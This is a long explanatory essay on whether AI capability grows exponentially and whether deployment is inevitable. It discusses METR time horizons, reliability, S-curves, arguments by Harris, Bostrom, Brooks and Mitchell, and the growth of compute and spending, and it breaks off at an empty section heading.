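# Is deep-learning progress exponential, and is its deployment only a matter of time?

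## The two claims and the terms they use

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, remembers a demonstration ride in a car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, as a "perfect drive in 2014 or something like that". In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done still".

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence rest on two claims. The first is that more money and computing power make the capability of AI systems grow exponentially, that is, by a constant factor in each equal period. The second is that any remaining gap between a system that does well in a test and one that people rely on every day will close with time. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though forecasters often assume it does.

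Suppose a driving system makes a serious mistake every 10 miles, and its engineers make exponential progress by doubling that distance every year. Patel put the human rate at one mistake in about 400,000 miles. The system would need a little over 15 doublings, and so more than 15 years, to match it. After ten years, the system would be about a thousand times better but would still make serious mistakes about 40 times as often as a person, so a sensible operator would keep a driver at the wheel. Now suppose a program sorts letters while a clerk checks the doubtful ones. It may be worth having at 90% accuracy. If it starts at 80% and gains two percentage points a year, it will reach 90% in five years with only linear progress.

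A person can accept one claim and doubt the other. Karpathy is close to that position. He told Patel that he was "actually optimistic" about AI and that it would spread through industry gradually. Some of the disagreement also depends on the meaning of deployment, which here is routine use at scale rather than a demonstration or a pilot. Karpathy sets a very high standard for cars, which is that people no longer need a driving licence. Someone who would accept a paid taxi service in a few cities would consider self-driving cars deployed much earlier.

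### From money to wide use

Several steps separate investment in AI from its everyday use. Money buys chips, buildings and electricity, which supply compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making or using an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute, data and research ideas together produce systems with higher test scores. Higher scores may or may not make a system reliable, meaning that it succeeds consistently and predictably across repeated runs and changed conditions. A reliable system comes into wide use if it is affordable, the law permits it, and insurers and customers accept it.

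Each link in the chain is measured in a different unit: dollars, operations, test scores, failures per thousand attempts, and hours of work in the world. A doubling at one link doesn't correspond to any fixed change at the next. The claim about exponential progress covers the links up to test scores, and the claim that use is only a matter of time covers the rest. A system can do well at one link and still fall short at the next. For example, Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in 2025, but Karpathy thought there were still very few of them because they were not yet economical.

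### What a model is

Deep learning is a way of making software by having a computer adjust numbers until the results are right, instead of having a programmer write the rules. The numbers, called parameters, belong to a neural network, which is a calculation done in many layers (hence "deep"). During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates the error remaining after training to the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network.

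A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a big network that its makers first train to predict the next fragment of text. They then train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a good score on a task. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer a request. Training uses compute once per model, while running uses it for every request. A model uses more compute when it works as an agent, in a loop where it can run programs, look at the results and try again.

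### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. No model can score above 100%, and as models get near that limit the benchmark saturates, meaning it no longer separates a good model from a better one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote that individual benchmarks "saturate increasingly quickly", which leaves no common scale for models several years apart.

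There are two well-known attempts to measure a wider range of ability than a single benchmark can. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks statistically into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this index has no unit a layman could interpret. Kwa and West's organisation, the Berkeley non-profit METR, uses human working time as its unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

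METR begins with tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, including identifying which of four file names is a shell script (3 seconds), repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on graphics chips (8 hours).

METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (Attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people know much less about the background of a task than someone who does such work every day, so a "two-hour task" means two hours for a new hire or a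 freelancer. For tasks without a usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29% in the later suite of 228.

The models attempt each task several times. For every model METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes might have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times. On the same curve, that model would have a 20% chance of succeeding at a five-hour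 task.

The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope of the trend gives the doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double (207 days in the original paper). The horizons are computed without the release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so the fit doesn't force the points into an exponential pattern. But they also found that the scale is uneven. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

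Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the model does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes techno-optimists who cite the chart as proof that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled human can do, but this extrapolates from programming tasks to nearly everything.

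METR's measure also has an upper limit, as METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task suite. As models approached that limit, the choice of analysis began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

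### Nines and the long tail

A 50% success rate is reasonable for comparing models but too low a standard for a product. Engineers count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Karpathy's rule of thumb is that every nine takes the same amount of work. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. It also says that it can't measure a 99% time horizon with its data, because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

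The later nines are often hard to reach because of a long tail of situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. Suppose there are 10,000 unusual road situations that the car can't handle, and each occurs once in a million trips. About one trip in a hundred then goes wrong. Fixing a hundred of these situations removes 1% of these failures. A visitor who takes twenty demonstration rides has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure, so a perfect drive in 2014 was compatible with a long wait for deployment.

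### Three things called "exponential"

When somebody says that AI is growing exponentially, the growing thing may be the inputs, a measured capability or the effects in the world.

Inputs are money, chips, compute and researchers' time, and they grow as long as somebody decides to pay. As a small-scale example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents at the company, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% from September. Capability is what a test measures. The report also estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An effect would be how much sooner a better model arrives as a result, which neither figure measures. Neither figure establishes a trend either. OpenAI accordingly treats the inputs, process and outputs of its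 research separately.

Capability on a benchmark can also differ from capability at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can manage in real research are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

AI's effects on the world are usually measured by economic output, which can grow exponentially but very slowly. Growth of 2% a year is exponential, with a doubling time of 35 years. Karpathy told Patel that he had looked for computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product and could not find them, because they spread so gradually that "GDP is the same exponential". He expects the same of AI. Patel expects growth to speed up, possibly to 20% a year, which would double output in under four years. He argues that an AI able to replace a worker differs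 from earlier inventions because it adds labour itself. Karpathy replied that computers had already been doing labour for decades. Agreement on benchmark scores would not necessarily settle this disagreement about economic growth.

### Why the early part of a curve settles little

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point where growth is steepest, and levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all three series start at 1. The linear series adds 1 per period, the exponential series doubles, and the S-curve starts out doubling but has a ceiling of 100. The figure in brackets is the number of doublings since the start.

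| Period | Linear | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1 | 2 (1.0) | 2 (1) | 2.0 (1.0) |
| 2 | 3 (1.6) | 4 (2) | 3.9 (2.0) |
| 3 | 4 (2.0) | 8 (3) | 7.5 (2.9) |
| 4 | 5 (2.3) | 16 (4) | 13.9 (3.8) |
| 6 | 7 (2.8) | 64 (6) | 39.3 (5.3) |
| 8 | 9 (3.2) | 256 (8) | 72.1 (6.2) |
| 10 | 11 (3.5) | 1,024 (10) | 91.2 (6.5) |

The three series are indistinguishable after one period. The linear one soon falls behind. The other two stay within 7% of each other up to period 3 but differ by a factor of eleven by period 10.

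The bracketed figures show the effect of a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The exponential series becomes a straight line that rises by one doubling per period. The linear series keeps getting flatter. The S-curve is straight for a while and then becomes horizontal.

Some errors also leave the slope on a logarithmic axis unchanged. If METR's human testers were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would move up by the same distance. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic timing error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

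Finding a ceiling in advance is much harder. Raising the ceiling of the S-curve in the table from 100 to 1,000 changes its value in period 3 only from 7.5 to 7.9. To tell the two curves apart at that stage, a researcher would need measurements accurate to within a few per cent, but METR estimates the historical error on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own trend. It has seen no slowdown, and small differences in data from only the left side of the curve would produce very different ceilings.

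## The argument that a technology is only a matter of time

It is hard to find the ceiling of a curve from its early part, but many people who expect AI to take over a task think they can do without it. As long as progress continues, they reason, the technology will come, whether growth is exponential, linear or slower still. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology is physically possible.
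2. Progress towards it will continue.
3. No barrier on the way is permanent.
4. Therefore the technology will arrive.

These steps contain no rate or date. They also aren't specific to AI, so a person could use them just as well for fusion power or flying cars.

### Three versions

In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016) argued that anyone who doubts that people will build superintelligent AI must reject one of just three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. The speed of improvement doesn't affect the conclusion, in his view, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He thinks that only something terrible enough to destroy civilisation could stop progress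 for good, since intelligence is too valuable to give up on. He added two conditions in passing, "unless we are interrupted" and "if we can".

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a general version of this idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom says this could be false if a capability is consistent with physics but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or if people could develop it but never do, even though research in general continues. He adds that people might obtain a capability and not use it, so the conjecture would not guarantee deployment even if it were true. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a stronger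 version that covers every capability the laws of physics allow, not just important basic ones, so a single trivial exception would refute it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version, the law of accelerating returns, adds a claim about the rate of progress. He argues that progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next, and that when one method nears its limit, another takes over. Bostrom (2009) describes Kurzweil's case as resting on exponential trends. Kurzweil also gives dates, so events can prove him wrong in a way that they can't prove Harris wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in the 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, reports that Kurzweil expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029.

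### Progress that never arrives

Imagine a technology whose quality engineers score on a scale, and which customers will accept at 1.2. It starts at zero and gains 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. After *n* years its score is

$$\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots+\frac1{2^n}=1-\frac1{2^n}$$

The score is 0.5 after one year, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three and 0.999 after ten. Work continues without interruption and the technology improves every year, but its score never passes 1, so customers never accept it. The claim that "any progress is enough" is therefore false in this case. If customers would accept 0.99, the same technology would satisfy them in its seventh year.

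A defender could reply that the ceiling at 1 is a permanent barrier, which premise 3 rules out. This makes the argument valid but circular, because premise 3 now means that nothing will keep the technology below the usable standard forever, which restates the conclusion.

A technology can still reach the level it needs when its yearly gains are shrinking. If the first gain is *a* and each later gain is *r* times the one before (with *r* below 1), the ceiling is *a*/(1 − *r*). With a first gain of 1/2 and *r* = 0.5, the ceiling is 1, so the technology never reaches 1.2. With *r* = 0.6, the ceiling is 1.25, and the technology reaches 1.2 in its seventh year. In the first two years, the two cases differ only in the second-year gain, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

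Yearly gains can also shrink towards zero and still add up to any total. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the score passes 1 in year three and 3 in year 30, but takes more than 33,000 years to pass 10. A forecast that this technology would eventually reach 10 would be correct but useless to customers.

### What repairs the argument, and who has to defend it

The conclusion would follow if the argument added either of two premises. One is that the present method's performance limit is above the standard needed for use. The other is that new methods will keep raising the limit until it is high enough.

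Someone who says that deep learning will let cars drive themselves everywhere, given more data and computing power, has to show from facts about deep learning that the present method can get that far. Kurzweil and Bostrom rely on new methods instead. Bostrom argues that a neglected capability will come by some indirect route, or else general advances will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. That is plausible for many capabilities, but the problem of halving gains can also apply to the series of new methods. If each new method raises the ceiling on performance by half as much as the last one did, the ceiling will never pass a fixed limit, however many methods are found.

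Anyone who forecasts that a technology will arrive has to defend one of these premises. It is even harder to defend the claim that it will never arrive, because that requires showing that every method falls short, including methods nobody has invented. Someone who says only that the case for arrival is incomplete doesn't have to prove anything about the limits of the technology.

### "Eventually" and "by a given date"

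No observation can refute the claim that a technology will arrive eventually, because its proponents can always say that it hasn't arrived yet. A claim that gives a date is useful because it can be proved wrong.

Bostrom points out that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. Predicting that a traveller will be at her destination five hours after setting out may be easier than predicting where she will be after one hour. We can predict her arrival because we know where she is going and roughly how long the journey takes. Without that knowledge, we can only say that she will get there if she keeps going and the road leads there.

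Most decisions depend on when a technology will arrive. A teenager considering becoming a lorry driver wants to know whether lorries will drive themselves in 2035 or in 2095, and "eventually" is consistent with both dates. An investor who needs the money back in ten years also needs to know when.

Harris offers a reasonable exception. He argues that nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligent AI safe, so the work shouldn't be delayed just because such AI is far off. He calls the appeal to a distant time horizon a "total non sequitur". But he then borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens send a message that they will arrive in 50 years, and much of the analogy's urgency comes from the 50-year figure. If the aliens had said only that they would come at some point, people would probably prepare much less.

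People move from "eventually" to a date in small steps. One step is to drop the conditions. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, presented Harris's three assumptions as enough to recognise the "inevitability" of superintelligent AI, but left out his condition "unless we are interrupted". Another step is to let confidence that a technology will arrive become confidence about when. In his 2019 post, Brooks reviewed Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla, which included complete autonomy by 2017 (made in 2015), sleeping at the wheel in about two years (made in 2017) and a million self-driving cars within a year (made in 2019). A commenter conceded that Musk's latest date was too early but liked such predictions because they "inspire others to accept the inevitability of a thing in nearer terms". Brooks answered that people act on such statements, for example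 by taking their hands off the steering wheel. He still expected capable self-driving cars to come "in the fullness of time", but "not next year".

Sceptics can confuse the two kinds of claim as well. In the same post, Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, as saying that driverless cars would join the traffic slowly over 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as the time until a car could drive anywhere without help. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence could surely drive, so it must be at least as far off. Another reader then produced a fuller statement, in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and a gradual spread over the following 30 to 50 years. On this wording, Urmson was estimating how long the cars would take to spread, which is a poor guide to when they would first work. Brooks's inference also doesn't apply to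 systems that do valuable work long before they can do everything a person can.

### The first-step fallacy

Premise 2 assumes that today's improvements are progress *towards* the technology in question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) doubts this in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from the linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies on one continuum with true AI at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

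The monkey does get higher, but height above the ground is the wrong measure of progress towards a Moon landing. Mitchell sees the same mistake in how companies and journalists described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general. She also cites the "expert systems" that companies built in the 1980s, which were programs made of rules that human specialists wrote down. The programs often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never thought to include. Adding rules improved the programs without bringing them much closer to common sense.

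The first-step fallacy is a reason to ask for evidence that a path leads to the goal, but it can't show that the path doesn't. In Mitchell's history, the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on simple examples but couldn't cope with complex ones, so a critic in 1990 might have dismissed them as a first step that led nowhere. With far more data, faster chips and better training methods, later networks solved many of the problems that the earlier ones couldn't. In 2021 Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and ChatGPT appeared the next year. The best evidence that a path leads to the goal would be that systems apply what they learn to tasks unlike those in their training, which Mitchell considered an open problem in 2021.

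The analogy is also weak support for concluding "never", because primates did land on the Moon. They got there by a method other than climbing trees, so Dreyfus's objection counts against extrapolating a single method but not against the premise about new methods.

### Brooks on exponentials and the speed of deployment

Brooks has been criticizing dated forecasts for longer than most. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) lists as one of the sins what he calls exponentialism, the assumption that a process that has grown exponentially will keep doing so. Even a trend that continues can take a very long time to reach the level that matters, as with the driving system that doubled its distance between mistakes every year. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives an example from quantum computing.

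Much of the internet's security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of very large numbers, and in theory a quantum computer could find them quickly. In 2001, researchers at IBM used one to factor 15, a number four binary digits long. By late 2024 the record was 35 binary digits. Each extra digit doubles the size of the number, so the record had doubled 31 times in 23 years. The shortest numbers in practical use have 1,024 binary digits, which would take another 989 doublings. Brooks estimates that this will take another 500 years, but at the rate implied by his own figures it would take about 730.

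The number grows exponentially and its digit count grows linearly, by about 1.3 digits a year, but the wait is the same by either measure. Better error correction could shorten the wait enormously, but that would be a new method, not a continuation of the trend. Brooks doubts that anyone will invent such a method, test it and put it into production within ten years.

Brooks's other long-standing complaint is that people overestimate the speed of deployment. In 2017 he wrote that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people imagine (reproduced in the Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*). He told Inverse that he still saw factory computers running Windows 3.0, which dates from 1990. His more recent *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives rough figures. A research idea needs ten to twenty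 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype can build up within months. Software typically needs twenty years or more to go from a working product to mass use, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. He thinks forecasters go wrong by applying the speed of one process to another.

A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that everyone in his examples had made it too. That is a weak answer, because he picked the examples and offered no figures on whether adoption has sped up. His own scorecard includes a case that surprised him, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calls this a very high sustained growth rate for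 a complex technology.

### How Brooks's predictions have done

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had thought a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025, but he has still not seen one do so. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also discusses his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, which annoyed some readers who thought it too gloomy. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

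This record is good evidence against people who promised early dates, but weaker evidence about how long technologies take to arrive. A "no earlier than" prediction can't fail by being too optimistic, because it stays correct even if the technology never arrives.

Brooks also scores his own predictions, and the scores depend on how he defines his terms. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would run in a major US city before 2032, even in a limited area. In 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in five major cities, and its app offered to take Brooks to his house, though the car dropped him off somewhere else. Brooks still treats the prediction as open. He argues that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, whereas Waymo has staff who advise the cars remotely and gig workers who come out to shut doors. He also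 predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. For that prediction, he relaxed the definition and counted Waymo, because he expects to be right either way. If he applied the relaxed definition to the first prediction too, Waymo would probably have beaten his 2032 date by several years.

### Human beings as proof, and the record of "never"

Supporters of the argument have two strong replies to all this. One is that machine intelligence is physically possible, because human brains are made of ordinary matter and can hold conversations, prove theorems and drive. Harris relies on this point, and Brooks also accepts it. Buteau's *Lessons from Rodney Brooks* quotes him in 1990 calling human beings an "existence proof" that intelligent entities are possible.

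That settles premise 1 for any task that people already do. It also shows that at least one method has a ceiling at or above the human level. But that method was evolution followed by years of childhood, and its success is little evidence about the ceiling of a network trained on text or camera images. Nor does it show when a machine will be able to do the task, or at what price.

The other reply is that sceptics have a poor record of their own. One of Brooks's readers recalled that in 2014 experts thought a program able to win at Go was at least ten years away, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Brooks himself once cited some old predictions as examples that had aged badly, but 37 years later he agreed that they had aged well.

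Optimists who named dates have done no better. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The following year Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction in 10 or 15 years. The safest forecasts are that something will not happen in the next year or two. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicts that artificial general intelligence will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

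A critic can do well on forecasts like this and still be badly wrong in the long run. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who says "not this year" will be right nine times out of ten, but the technology has about an 88% chance of arriving within twenty years.

The failed predictions of "never" do support the premise that new methods keep arriving. Brooks traces today's language models back to the first mathematical neurons in 1943, through the type that became standard in 1960 and the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. Critics declared the approach dead many times along the way. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published papers about it. He counts this as correct because language models took off in 2023 and the key paper dates from 2017, but he admits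 that he had no idea it would be language models. A person can have good grounds for expecting another method without knowing what it will be good at, and so without knowing whether it will reach the threshold they care about. Brooks's history also follows an approach that succeeded, and not all do. Hyperloop, a scheme for high-speed travel in tubes, also had supporters, but every company that set out to commercialise it has closed.

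## How money, compute and AI-assisted research feed growth

The argument's second premise is that progress will continue. Better AI models have so far required more compute and more research, both of which cost money. People who expect exponential growth usually argue that two feedback loops will keep compute and research increasing.

In the first loop, a company sells access to its models and spends the revenue, along with money from investors who expect more revenue, on chips and data centres. It uses these to train a better model, which earns more. In the second loop, often called recursive self-improvement, the company's researchers use the current model to write code and run experiments. This helps them find better training methods sooner, and those methods produce a model that helps them even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,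 expect the first loop to be slower.

Growth from a feedback loop can still level off if the gains shrink fast enough. If the first round of reinvestment makes a company 50% bigger, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and so on, it never reaches 2.4 times its original size. So we can conclude very little from the existence of a loop without measuring how much each round adds.

### The money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own much of the computing capacity that AI companies use. After their first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some of this spending is for things other than AI.

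The AI companies' revenue is smaller but growing faster. They usually report it as a run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In late 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that Anthropic projected a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026. Anthropic's actual run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026).

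If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four big firms planned to spend. This leaves out other AI revenue, including Google's from its own models. Even so, the first loop probably doesn't pay for itself yet. Much of the difference comes from profits on advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing, and from investors, who can change their minds much faster than customers.

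### Three factors and their product

Forecasters often combine the inputs into one quantity, effective compute, which grows as the product of three factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{compute per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and a company with the same chips can train as if it had three times as many.

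The first two factors together give the growth of actual compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You and colleagues (2026) that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster in the years up to 2024, by four to five times a year, according to Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024). Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would have multiplied capacity by only about 190 by the spring of 2026, so these estimates don't agree well even about past growth.

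Spending grew 1.77-fold in 2026. Dividing 3.3 by 1.77 gives about 1.9-fold growth in compute per dollar. That probably overstates how much the chips have improved in value for money, because the firms have also moved money from ordinary servers to AI chips. They can only keep doing that until most of the budget goes to AI.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to give each model a capability score *C*, and then relate it to the model's training compute *F*:

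$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same yearly gain from compute alone would require exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

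The plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. It is this wide mainly because *k* appears in an exponential and is estimated from only three families of four models each. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give a *k* of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, and estimated a ninefold gain a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

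Other estimates are mostly lower. The survey by Cunningham and colleagues cites an earlier paper by Ho and others, which puts the gain at 3 times a year for the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Another estimate, for the whole of training, is 3.5 times a year, but Ho's own 2026 estimate is 10. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year.

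| Factor | Growth per year | Range or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.77× | one year's plans, four firms |
| Compute per dollar | 1.9× | includes the shift towards AI chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Effective compute | about 20× | 3.3× to 165× |

With the narrower range of 3 to 10 for the annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 33 a year. Almost all the uncertainty comes from algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can buy directly.

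Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that efficiency in the first stage of training improved by 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. If new methods mainly help big models, companies get the full benefit only if they keep building bigger ones. A slowdown in spending would then also reduce efficiency gains.

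### Why spending growth must slow

If the four firms' capital spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to about $7.1 trillion in 2030, about 9.8 times as much.

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion in 2026. If it grows 5% a year, including inflation, it will be about $39 trillion in 2030. Four companies would then be spending the equivalent of 18% of GDP, up from a little over 2% now. All private investment in the country, including houses, factories and machinery, makes up about 18% today. By 2034 the four companies' spending would exceed the whole of GDP. They build and sell all over the world, so American GDP is only a point of comparison, but using a larger economy would push that date back by only a few years.

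AI could raise GDP enough to allow more spending, as Patel expects. But spending that grew by 77% a year would overtake output before 2037, even if output grew by 20% a year from 2026. Spending growth must eventually slow to the growth rate of whatever funds it.

Compute could keep growing quickly even if spending growth slowed. If spending grew by 20% a year from 2026, it would still double to $1.5 trillion by 2030. If compute per dollar also kept improving 1.9-fold a year, total compute would double about every ten months instead of every seven. On a logarithmic scale, the line would bend but still rise steeply.

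### Chips, power and construction time

The supply of chips also limits how much compute money can buy. Second Thoughts argues that AI grew so fast partly because the manufacturing capacity and training data it needed already existed. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Manufacturers could quickly switch that capacity to AI, and there were huge quantities of digital text to train on.

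AI can grow by taking over existing capacity only until it uses all of it. Suppose AI starts with 5% of the world's suitable chip production and needs 3.3 times as many chips each year. It will need all of that production in about two and a half years. After that, AI companies can add computing power only as fast as manufacturers build factories or improve the chips. The real process is more gradual, because some of the 3.3-fold growth comes from better chips. AI can also use up spare electricity and grid connections in the same way.

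A data centre may take a year or two to build, while chip factories and large power stations usually take several years. Companies therefore have to commit money long before they know whether customers will want the result, and a sudden rise in revenue can't produce more compute straight away.

These limits may still leave a lot of room for growth. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and other researchers at Epoch AI (2024) judged that electricity would be the tightest constraint, ahead of chip manufacturing, but that companies could still carry out training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. Training runs would then have grown about 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, slightly below the earlier trend. Epoch was estimating what is technically feasible, and investors would still have to decide that such a run was worth the cost.

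### What a slowdown would do to capability

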